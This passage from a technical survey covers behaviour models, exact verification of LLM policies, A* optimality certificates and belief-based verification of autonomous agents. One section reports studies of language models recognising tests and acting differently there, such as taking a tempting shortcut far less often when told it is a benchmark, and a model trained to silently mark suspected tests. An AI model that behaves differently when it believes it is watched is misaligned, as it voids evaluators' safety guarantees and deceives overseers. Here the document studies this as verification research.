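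Consider 100 episodes in exactly these proportions. The ten faulty ones contribute one visit each and the other 90 contribute ten each, which makes 910 visits, or 9.1 per episode. Ten visits end in failure, 90 end with the agent stopping, and 810 lead to another visit. A Markov chain with a single state for "in the workshop" gets the probabilities 10/910, 90/910 and 810/910. The fitted chain and the agent compare as follows:

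| | Agent | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failing at some point in the episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk of failing on the first visit | 0.1 | 0.1/9.1 ≈ 0.011 |
| Risk of failing later, after one safe visit | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average number of visits in an episode that fails | 1 | 9.1 |

The overall risk comes out right, although the chain spreads the failures over the whole episode. To see why, let F be the share of episodes that fail and v the average number of visits. The chain's risk of failure on each visit is F/v, and its chance of another visit is 1 − 1/v, because each episode leaves the workshop for good exactly once. The risk r of failing at some point is therefore

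r = F/v + (1 − 1/v) r.

Subtracting (1 − 1/v) r from both sides gives r/v = F/v, so r = F. The number of visits cancels out. It affects how long the chain stays in the workshop but not the proportion of exits that are failures.

The same thing happens in chains with many states, if the traces are complete episodes and the program uses the raw counts. The agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it, counting the start of an episode as an entry. The fitted chain therefore reproduces the average number of transitions per episode between each pair of states, including transitions into failure. A verifier who compared the chain's overall failure rate with the recorded one would find that they match exactly, whether or not the agent had hidden modes.

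A monitor that relied on this chain would be useless because it would calculate the same 0.9 chance of staying safe on every visit. With θ = 0.95 it would raise an alarm on all 910 visits, 900 of them harmless, and with θ = 0.85 it would never raise one.

Adding one predicate, "the agent has already made a safe visit in this episode", fixes most of the error. The chain then has a first-visit state, from which 10 of 100 departures lead to failure, and a later-visit state, from which none do. Both risks are now correct. The chain still doesn't capture that the safe agent makes exactly ten visits, which would require a counter.

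Even the repaired chain gives a risk of 0.1 before the first visit. Nobody could get a better estimate from the trace, because the two modes look the same up to that point. A verifier who could read the agent's internal mode would know whether the episode was going to fail.

### Language models without memory

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) assumes that the agent has no hidden modes. Its tool verifies an agent that queries a language model for an action at each step. The tool needs a complete description of the environment as a controlled Markov process, the kind of environment that Richens and colleagues assume.

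An encoder I turns each state s into a prompt, the language model f generates text from it, and a parser O extracts an action from that text, so the policy is π(s) = O(f(I(s))). The tool starts in the initial state, computes the policy's action, adds every state the action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of the unsafe event. The result has no sampling error because the tool covers every state the agent can reach.

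One of the test environments is a frozen lake of 16 squares. The agent has to reach the far corner without falling through a hole, but it moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models. Four of them fell in with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0 because it could reach only four squares, none of them a hole. The shortest path to the goal passes through seven squares, so it could not reach the goal either.

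These results are exact because of two restrictions. The tool fixes the model's random seed, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, and the prompt contains only the current state. The workshop agent can't occur in this setting, because an agent that returned to a state would get the same prompt and choose the same action, whatever happened on its first visit.

The language model may do a lot of computation while it composes an answer, and could even run all of A* on a map in the prompt. This computation affects the next step only through the action, so the table of states and actions is a complete behaviour model for this kind of agent.

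Many agents keep a transcript of their earlier steps in the prompt. Verifying such an agent in the same way would require including the transcript in the modelled state. With four possible actions, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, took more than four hours on a lake with just 17 modelled states. The method also does not cover agents that sample their answers at random, which Gross and colleagues list as a limitation.

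### Models that recognise tests

Language models can have something like the workshop agent's hidden mode when their internal state encodes an estimate of whether they are being tested. If that estimate affects a model's behaviour, tests and ordinary use produce traces mostly from different modes. A statistical guarantee based on the tests would then not apply to ordinary use.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. The scores partly reflect the style of whichever model wrote the transcript, which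 accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked, so it doesn't show whether they act on that recognition.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which stated awareness of a test had little effect. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test led to modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage from its report on the model quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic notes that the model may use the same representations to recognise attempts at misuse, in which case they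 would also operate outside tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offers a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced the rate from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. An evaluator who tested Fable 5.2 only with the benchmark line could have estimated the 7% rate more precisely by doing more runs, but would not have discovered the 34% rate.

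Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

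A possible explanation is that the models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they worked out that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. The runs with the right guess may also have differed in other ways. If this explanation is correct, a behaviour model with two modes, "test" and "real use", would be too coarse, because its "test" mode would combine guesses that lead to different actions.

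Developers have begun to look inside models for such guesses. Anthropic reports that internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how those choices changed, so readers don't know whether to expect better or worse behaviour in real use.

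Such figures also depend on how well the readouts work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of all six models studied. It is harder to establish whether a model took a particular prompt for a test, and researchers usually have no correct answer to compare with. A model's own remarks are a poor substitute for one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. From the earlier version to the later one, the share of tests that the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

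Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it took the prompt for a test, so they could tell when it did. They also trained it not to mention this in its written reasoning. The model added the sign on nearly all questions from two well-known multiple-choice tests and on about 15% of real user conversations. When the prompt stated that this was not a test, the rate fell below 1%.

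Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using the model's internal activity and three families of methods fitted to the original model. The best version of each had a median score of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts, on the same scale, where guessing gives 0.5. On one of the four sets, none of the three did detectably better than guessing, although the researchers consider their model an easy case because it relies on conspicuous cues.

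## Proving that no better plan exists: the open list as evidence

A plan validator such as VAL can confirm that the route S-B-G reaches G for 6, but not that it is the cheapest route. On the five-town map, a customer can add up the other two routes by hand, but a realistic map has too many routes for that. When a planner reports that a task has no solution, the customer doesn't even have a plan to check. To discourage guessing, the first international competition for proving unsolvability disqualified a planner from a whole group of tasks if it wrongly reported one of them as unsolvable (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017, *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*).

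A plan is usually short, and anyone can check it by going through its steps. But a proof that no plan exists, or no better one, can be exponentially long in the size of the task, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. This worst case is unavoidable unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not. Many tasks still have manageable proofs, and a search program already stores much of what they need.

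### Programs that prove their answers

A *certifying algorithm* returns an easily checked proof with each answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheme in which the user gives a program an input x and receives an answer y and a *witness* w. A separate program, the checker, accepts if w proves that y is correct for x. The user has to trust only the checker, which is usually much simpler than the program that found the answer.

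One of their examples is whether we can colour the points of a network red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no. A certifying program that answers yes also returns a colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every line differ. If the program answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because the colours would have to alternate around the loop and can't. The user needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but doesn't need to know that every network without a colouring contains such a loop.

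Like a check with VAL, a witness covers only one answer. If the checker rejects, the answer may be wrong, or the mistake may be only in the witness. Certifying programs are still easier to test, because a developer can run them on any input and see whether the checker accepts, whereas ordinary testing requires inputs whose correct answers the developer already knows.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including some for shortest paths. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah formally verified a checker for shortest paths.

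For a road map, one number per town can be enough to prove that no shorter route exists. Uniform-cost search on the five-town map assigns 0 to S, 2 to A, 3 to B, 5 to D and 6 to G. The checker tests whether any road raises the number by more than the road's length. For instance, the road from A to G raises it by 4 and has length 5. All six roads pass. The number rises by 6 in total on any route from S to G, so every such route has a length of at least 6.

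This method works as long as the checker can go through every town and road. In planning, a state is a combination of facts, and a task with only 50 yes-or-no facts can have 2^50 states, about a thousand trillion. A practical certificate must therefore cover most of these states without listing them.

### Three lemmas about states and costs

The optimality certificate of Dold and colleagues is based on a property φ of pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the cost spent on reaching it. To show that no plan costs less than a bound B, the certificate contains a definition of φ and proofs of three statements:

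- **Initial state lemma:** φ holds for the initial state at cost 0.
- **Inductivity lemma:** if φ holds for (s, c), and an action leads from s to s′ at a total cost below B, then φ also holds for s′ at that total cost.
- **Goal lemma:** φ does not hold for any goal state at a cost below B.

Suppose that these lemmas hold but there is a plan that costs less than B. We can follow the plan action by action and pair each state with the cost so far. φ holds for the first pair by the initial state lemma. The cost so far stays below B, so φ holds for each later pair by the inductivity lemma. φ then holds for a goal state at a cost below B, which contradicts the goal lemma. So there is no such plan.

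*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025), a talk on the same work, adds the converse, that a suitable φ exists whenever no plan costs less than B. One choice is the set of all pairs that the actions can reach, but φ can also include pairs that never occur, which makes short descriptions possible.

The customer needs two checks. A validator such as VAL confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost. The optimality verifier then takes this cost as B and checks the certificate against the original task. If both succeed, the plan is optimal.

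Dold and colleagues write the task and the proofs as *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, inequalities between whole-number sums of variables that are each 0 or 1. Each fact about the state has its own variable, and other variables hold the binary digits of the cost. Most of the proof rules are simple arithmetic, such as adding two constraints or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. For example, dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 3 by 2 gives x + y ≥ 2, so x and y must both be 1. An existing program, VeriPB, can check such proofs.

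### How A* supplies the property

A* can construct φ from its open and closed lists. For a state closed at cost g, φ holds at every cost of g or more. For an open state s, φ holds at every cost of B − h(s) or more. A plan that reaches s at such a cost must cost at least B in total, provided that h(s) does not overestimate the cost of getting from s to the goal.

The part of the program that computes the estimates must prove this condition with a *heuristic certificate*. The certificate contains a property that holds for s at cost B − h(s) or more, carries over to every state that the actions can reach from there within the bound, and excludes the goal at any cost below B. The final φ holds wherever a closed entry or one of these properties holds.

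Dold and colleagues show how to produce heuristic certificates for two kinds of estimate. One comes from a *pattern database*, which is built from a simplified task that leaves out some of the facts in the full one. The database is a table of the lowest cost of reaching the goal from every state of the simplified task. Any plan for the full task also works in the simplified one at the same cost, so these estimates are never too high. A single property covers the whole table, so most of the proof appears only once.

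The *maximum heuristic* is calculated as if actions never made a fact false, and as if making several facts true were only as hard as making the hardest one true. It needs a new property for every state it evaluates.

A* has no value for B until it finds a plan, but it has to record its reasoning while it searches. It therefore uses placeholders for the costs that depend on B and defines them at the end. When it discards a path because it has already found another path to the same state that costs no more, it also records the comparison of their costs.

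If a bug in A* makes the resulting proof invalid, the verifier will reject it, because the verifier relies only on the task and the proof rules.

### The certificate for the five-town map

The A* run on the five-town map ended with S, A, B and G on the closed list and D on the open list. The route S-B-G costs 6, so B, the bound, is 6. To avoid confusion with the town B, the rest of this example simply uses the number. The two lists give the following property:

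| Town | Source of the entry | Costs at which φ holds |
|---|---|---|
| S | closed at 0 | 0 or more |
| A | closed at 2 | 2 or more |
| B | closed at 3 | 3 or more |
| G | closed at 6 | 6 or more |
| D | open, with h(D) = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 or more |

The initial state lemma holds because the table allows S at cost 0. The goal lemma holds because it allows G only at 6 or more. For the inductivity lemma, we take each road, start from the lowest cost allowed at its beginning, and compare the total with the lowest cost allowed at its end:

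| Road | Lowest total on arrival | Lowest cost φ allows there |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| S to B | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| S to D | 0 + 5 = 5 | 2 |
| A to G | 2 + 5 = 7 | 6 |
| B to G | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| D to G | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |

The total on arrival is never too low, so the lemma holds and no route has a total below 6. The lemma only concerns totals below the bound, so totals of 6 or more don't need checking, but including them makes the argument easier to follow.

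The property allows D at a cost of 2, although no route reaches D at a cost below 5. This is harmless, because a driver who reached D at a cost of 2 would still need another 4 to get to G, for a total of 6.

A* had to expand A rather than leave it on the open list, because the estimate h(A) = 3 is too low to rule A out. φ would hold for A only at 6 − 3 = 3 or more, but the road from S reaches A at 2.

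The last row of the road table needs the cost of the road from D to G, which A* never looked up because it used the estimate h(D) = 4 instead. If someone had typed in this number without justification, the program would have to examine the road after all to prove it. A pattern database would already have taken the road into account when it built its table. The proof has to derive each estimate from the task, which contains only towns, roads and costs, so an argument from airline distances would not be enough by itself.

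### What happens when the search has a bug

In the earlier five-town example, both faulty versions of A* returned S-A-G, with a cost of 7. Certifying that route as optimal would require a proof that no route costs less than 7, and the proof fails in a different place for each fault.

The program that stops as soon as it puts G on the open list never expands B. With the correct estimate h(B) = 3, φ holds for B only at 7 − 3 = 4 or more. The road from S reaches B at 3, so the inductivity lemma fails. The estimates are correct, so the lemma fails because the search stopped too early.

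The program with the faulty estimate h(B) = 5 stops at the right moment given its own estimates. Its φ holds for B at any cost of 7 − 5 = 2 or more, which includes the cost of 3 at which the search reaches B. But the heuristic certificate for B can't be valid. The road from B to G costs 3, so φ would also have to hold for G at 2 + 3 = 5, and the goal lemma excludes G at any cost below 7.

In both cases, a customer who knows nothing about A* can find out that the program has not proved its claim. No other program could prove it either. S-B-G costs 6, so Dold and colleagues' theorem rules out a valid certificate for a bound of 7.

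A certificate can also be invalid when the answer is right. Suppose the road from D to G cost 3 instead of 4, but A* still used h(D) = 4. It would return S-B-G, which would still be the cheapest route. The entry for D would allow a cost of 2, and 2 + 3 = 5 is below 6, so the check would fail. A certificate that allowed D only at 5 or more would pass. The failed check would show that h(D) is too high, even though the error did not affect the route.

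### The cost of the proof

Dold and colleagues show that writing the proof multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant factor. Recording a closed state takes time proportional to the number of facts in the task, and so does generating the state. The proof also needs a step for every action from a closed state, but A* already generates the results of those actions.

The analysis assumes that the heuristic can also produce its certificates with constant-factor overhead. Dold and colleagues prove this for the maximum heuristic and for a fairly simple implementation of pattern databases. Faster implementations skip some states of the simplified task, and the appendix gives a modified certificate for these implementations.

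They report no experiments, and a constant factor can still be large. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, 2025) compares practical results for related programs. SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be true, typically spend at most about 10% of their solving time writing proofs, and checking those proofs takes up to about ten times as long as solving. Writing the more expressive proofs that VeriPB checks has sometimes slowed solvers tenfold or more. Koops lists automated planning among VeriPB's applications but gives this slowdown for the applications in general.

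More recent tools may narrow this gap. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), Koops and colleagues report overheads close to those of SAT solving for a set of pseudo-Boolean optimisation tools that includes a formally verified checker. Nobody has yet shown similar overheads for A* on large planning tasks.

Storage could also be a problem. Helmert gives a speed of 30 million states per second for a fast search program, so a one-minute search could process 1.8 billion states. If the proof used just 100 bytes per state, it would take up 180 gigabytes.

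The best experimental evidence for optimality certificates in planning comes from earlier methods. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) tested two and found that verification took a lot of computation but was feasible, and all the certificates produced passed. Dold and colleagues point out that one of these methods requires a reformulation that makes the task exponentially larger, and that it is unclear how to use the other efficiently with pattern databases. They conjecture that their own certificates will suit many more planners.

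### When there is no plan at all

A proof that a task has no solution can ignore costs. Eriksson and colleagues use a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and is *inductive*, meaning that no action leads out of it. The agent starts in this set and can't leave it, so it can never reach the goal. Such a set exists exactly when the task is unsolvable.

If all three roads into G closed, the set {S, A, B, D} would be a certificate that G is unreachable. The remaining roads run from S to A, B and D, so none leaves the set.

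The set can be enormous and still have a short description. For example, a puzzle might start with one of 50 lamps on. Each action switches any two lamps, and the goal is to have all of them off. The actions can reach every state with an odd number of lamps on, about 563 trillion states. A program that visited 30 million per second would need about seven months to visit them all. But "an odd number of lamps is on" describes the whole set. This description is true at the start and false at the goal, and every action keeps it true because switching two lamps changes the number that are on by 2, 0 or −2.

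Eriksson and colleagues identify several formats in which a verifier can check such sets efficiently. One is the *binary decision diagram*, a compact representation of a logical formula, which would need at most a few hundred nodes for the lamps. They show how several kinds of planner can produce these certificates, including some that use A*-style search and some that handle whole sets of states at once. In their experiments, producing certificates added a tolerable overhead, while checking them took a lot of computation but was feasible in practice.

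Wang and Abdulaziz deal with *temporal planning*, in which actions take time and can overlap. In their running example, an agent has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. If the agent had only one match that burned for five minutes and the repair took six, no plan would exist.

Adding certificates to the best temporal planners would require major changes to their code. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore use an existing model checker instead of a planner. Their system translates the task into *timed automata*, which are automata with clocks. The model checker explores these automata and produces a certificate that they can't reach the goal, which a formally verified checker then validates.

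The certificate is about the automata, so it applies to the cellar only if the translation preserved the task. Wang and Abdulaziz used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to verify both the translation and its implementation. The user doesn't have to trust the model checker, but the program that prepares the task for translation is unverified. The method also requires every numeric quantity to have a finite range.

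*The Refutation Gap*, which is about proving that a program has the smallest possible size, acknowledges a similar weakness in its own results. Its translation into logic omits some candidate programs on the grounds that this can't affect the minimum size. The certificate proves that the resulting formula has no solution, but not that the omissions were justified. In Dold and colleagues' design, the verifier itself confirms that the constraints match the original planning task.

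### Certificates from other searches

Whether S-B-G is a cheapest route depends only on the map and the request, not on which program returned it, so a certificate from any source is enough.

Uniform-cost search finished with every town closed and an empty open list. Its certificate gives a lower bound of 5 for D, whereas the A* certificate gives 2, and both are valid. The Bellman-Ford algorithm keeps no open list, but it ends with the same costs as uniform-cost search, so it gives the same certificate. Any of these programs could supply the proof for a route taken from the stored table.

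Suppose that a certificate gives each town one whole number, the lowest cost it allows there, and that G keeps the number 6. S must have 0 by the initial state lemma. B must have 3, since a higher number would exclude drivers who arrive from S at a cost of 3, and a lower one would let them reach G for less than 6. A can have 1 or 2, and D can have 2, 3, 4 or 5. So there are eight valid certificates. They have the same numbers for the towns on the cheapest route and differ on the others, including D, the only town A* left on its open list.

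The agent's own lists are still a convenient source for the proof, because A* can write it from them as it searches. Without the lists, someone has to find another suitable property, which for a difficult task may mean repeating most of the search. A clever argument like the one about the lamps can take much less work than either approach, but no general method finds such arguments quickly.

Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, made the relation between the lists and the proof precise. Using Isabelle, he proved that valid certificates are sound and that A* can supply them. His formalisation doesn't cover the length of the proofs, so it doesn't confirm the constant-factor overhead. The theorem about A* starts from a "snapshot", a pair of lists that must meet these main conditions:

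- The initial state is on the closed list at cost 0.
- Every goal state on the closed list has a cost of at least B.
- Every action from a closed state leads either to a state that is closed at no higher cost, or to an open state where the cost so far plus the estimate is at least B. Goal states are exempt.
- The open states have valid heuristic certificates.

The theorem applies to any two lists that meet these conditions, regardless of the order in which the states entered them or whether a search took place. It would apply even if a person wrote the two lists for the five-town map by hand.

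Traytel notes in the archive entry, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, that AI models wrote the formalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash produced the part up to the soundness theorem under his guidance, and Claude Fable 5 produced the rest with little intervention. Readers who trust Isabelle can likewise accept the proofs without trusting the models or knowing how the models found them, but they still have to check that the definitions express what Dold and colleagues meant.

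A valid certificate therefore doesn't show how an agent chose its plan. Suppose a developer runs A* once, saves the certificate, and ships it with the stored table. The table returns S-B-G with a proof that lists S, A, B and G as closed and D as open. The proof is correct, but the deployed agent has never had a closed or open list. Another agent might pick a route at random, request a certificate from a second planner, and try again if the planner can't provide one. This agent would also return a cheapest route with a valid proof.

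A customer who asks whether a cheaper route exists can use the lists as evidence as long as the three lemmas hold, even if the lists don't record what the agent did. The same certificate can't show an auditor whether the agent considered D, because that depends on the agent's internal state. The auditor would need to know that the entry for D was in the agent's memory before it returned S-B-G, and that this memory belonged to the process that made the choice.

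## Verifying what an agent believes and chooses

Questions like the auditor's about D also arise after accidents. If a driverless car hits someone, investigators will want to know whether the car had registered the person and what it was trying to do. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that people need to know why such software chose an action, as well as what it did and when.

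One robot might cause harm accidentally because it had wrong information, while another might do so deliberately, having recorded the danger and gone ahead anyway. Given the same sensor readings, both could take the same actions, so a behaviour model might not distinguish them.

### Two safety formulas

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, propose replacing the usual safety formula with one about beliefs. In both formulas, □ means "at every moment from now on", ¬ means "not" and B means "the agent believes":

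- **□ ¬bad:** nothing bad ever happens.
- **□ B ¬bad:** the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

To prove the first formula for a car, a verifier needs a model of everything that affects the outcome, including other drivers, the road surface and the brakes. Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can model all this accurately, and that the assumptions such a model needs tend to be hidden in its code. To prove the second formula, the verifier needs only the agent's program and a list of the inputs it can receive.

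Neither formula implies the other. A car whose sensors miss a cyclist could satisfy the second formula and still hit the cyclist. A car that mistakes a plastic bag for a child would violate that formula even though nothing bad is happening.

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". This is weaker than the formula, because an agent with no belief either way would fit the paraphrase. Suppose a car's distance sensor fails and leaves the car with no belief about the gap ahead. The rule "never accelerate if you believe the gap is unsafe" would let it accelerate, but "accelerate only if you believe the gap is safe" would not. For their cruise-control agent, Dennis and colleagues verified a property of the stricter kind:

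□ (A accelerate → B safe)

Here A means the action is the last one the agent took. The formula requires that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

Fisher and colleagues also compare the agent with a human pilot. Authorities certifying an aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe. Nobody can prove this about a pilot, but a verifier can examine a program's choices in detail.

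### Agents with explicit beliefs

The method applies to *belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents*. An agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Programmers write these agents in specialised languages, such as Gwendolen, which Dennis and colleagues used.

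A Gwendolen program consists mainly of initial beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. The cruise-control agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit. One plan for this goal applies when the agent believes it can accelerate. It infers this from its beliefs that the gap is safe and that the driver is pressing neither pedal. If the agent stops believing the gap is safe while the driver is not braking, it uses another plan to apply the brakes.

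A model checker called AJPF runs the program itself, instead of a simplified model, and explores all its possible executions. It determines whether the agent has a belief, goal or intention by looking at the program's state:

- The agent *believes* f if f follows from its stored beliefs by the rules of the programming language.
- It has the *goal* f if f is in its stored set of goals.
- It *intends* f if f is one of its goals and it has selected a plan to achieve it.

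This differs from Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes beliefs to predict behaviour. A second cruise controller could respond to the same signals in the same way, and be just as safe on the road, without storing any beliefs. □ (A accelerate → B safe) would be true of the first controller but false of the second, so the formula is about internal state.

The verifier also has to decide which inputs the agent might receive. In these systems, a separate component called the abstraction engine turns measurements into simple facts. For example, it might turn a fuel pressure reading into "thruster broken". Dennis and colleagues read the code of this component and listed every fact it could send.

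The cruise-control agent can receive four beliefs: that the gap is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating and that the driver is braking. Each can be present or absent, giving 16 combinations. A test environment chooses among them at random, and AJPF follows every possible choice. Some combinations are odd, such as a driver accelerating and braking at once, but a faulty sensor could produce that reading.

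### A satellite in formation

In the most detailed case study, satellites must take up positions in a formation in low Earth orbit. A leader agent assigns the positions. Each satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the satellite's agent can switch lines if one breaks.

Dennis and colleagues included their assumptions in each property. For example, they assumed that an agent that asks for a plan eventually believes it has one, and that an agent that carries out a plan eventually believes it has arrived. The results below come from a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory.

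| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If plans always arrive and work, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position in a line (no thruster can fail) | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if the x thruster can fail but switching fuel lines always repairs it and no failure forces an abort | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken (any thruster can fail) | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
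| The leader never believes it has given the left position to both the first satellite and another one | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| If all satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they have changed from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The number of possible inputs explains much of the growth in the first three rows. After each action, the agent could receive any combination of two facts in the first row, four in the second and eight in the third, which gives 4, 16 and 256 combinations. Dennis and colleagues could not extend the second property to failures of all three thrusters because AJPF would have taken too long. AJPF processed only about 3.5 states per second in the third row. They call the technology "very slow" and attribute this partly to running the real program.

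The checks nevertheless found mistakes that testing had missed. The team had already tested the software in simulation and on physical models of the satellites, including with an extra agent that deliberately caused hardware failures. Model checking showed that the program lacked plans for some rapid changes, such as a repaired thruster reporting another fault, so the team added the missing plans. Fisher and colleagues describe another bug, in which a satellite could try to move to two places at once if it received a new position while returning to its path after a fuel leak.

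### When the beliefs are false

Fisher and colleagues accept that a true proof about an agent's beliefs does not prevent harm if those beliefs are false. They separate checking that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from checking that its beliefs are accurate. Their method does only the first, so engineers have to analyse the sensors and control systems by other means.

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot searching for a trapped person on a grid of nine squares. They used model checking to show that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the person, they added three assumptions: the robot sees the person exactly when both are in the same square, it is always right about its own position, and the person does not move. An automatic theorem prover then confirmed the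 conclusion. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

The argument that the cruise-control agent's car won't collide has three parts. AJPF showed that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. Loos and colleagues had already used another program, KeYmaera, to prove that cars following a certain distance rule do not collide. Dennis and colleagues assumed the third part, that the agent believes the gap is safe only when the distance rule holds.

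Suppose a programmer forgot to include the distance the car travels before it reacts. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, the car would need at least 30 metres more than the program calculated. The agent would believe that a dangerous gap was safe, and both existing proofs would still be correct. Dividing the work therefore helps only if someone also verifies how the agent forms its beliefs. That may be feasible for a distance calculation, but it is much harder for a camera system that recognises pedestrians.

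### What the labels mean

Another objection is that labelling a stored fact "safe" doesn't make it mean that anything is safe. In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, Wooldridge (2000) proposed that theories describing agents in mental terms should be *computationally grounded*, meaning that we can interpret them in terms of a concrete model of computation. Otherwise, he argued, we can't claim that they express properties of real systems. In *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents*, Su (2005) presents a grounded logic in which an agent's beliefs and desires depend on what it has observed (its local states).

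AJPF meets Wooldridge's requirement because its definitions of belief, goal and intention refer to a program's stored data. But this only shows that the word "safe" is in the belief store, not that it has its ordinary meaning. If a programmer replaced "safe" with "purple" everywhere in the cruise-control system, the car would drive exactly as before. But the agent would accelerate only when it believed "purple", so the original formula, which refers to "safe", would be false. The distance calculation that puts the label in the store connects it to safety, so the objection about labels leads back to the one about sensing.

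Labels can also mislead people who have read and approved them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart-home agent that had to respond to a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, an ethical rule that, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The developers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The residents needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a means to their safety. The rule therefore forbade the evacuation, even though its total value was 9.

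Each entry in the model looked reasonable, and the developers had not foreseen the result. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking two kinds of property. One is that the program applies its rules correctly, which the smart home did. The other is that the rules give the right result in particular scenarios, such as "whenever there is a fire, the agent evacuates the house". A verifier can state the second kind without referring to beliefs.

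### The planner stays hidden

Even an agent with explicit beliefs may leave much of its computation to other programs. In the satellite system, a separate component works out how to reach a position and gives the agent a named plan. The agent never examines the plan and only passes it to the component that controls the thrusters. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced every plan's name with the placeholder "plan" for the verification.

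A delivery agent on the five-town map calls A* to find a route and receives S-B-G. The model checker can examine whether the agent believes it has a route, whether it intends to reach G, and which of its own plans it has selected. A* ends with D on its open list, but D appears nowhere in the agent's beliefs. If the programmer replaced A* with uniform-cost search or the stored table, the verified model would stay the same.

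A programmer could expose the list by writing A* in the agent language and storing each entry as a belief, such as "D is open with f = 9". The verifier could then check whether the agent has this belief when it returns S-B-G. The agent would have it with A* but not with uniform-cost search, so the auditor would have an answer about D. But every expansion would add to the states that the model checker has to explore, and at a few states per second, checking would quickly become impractical.

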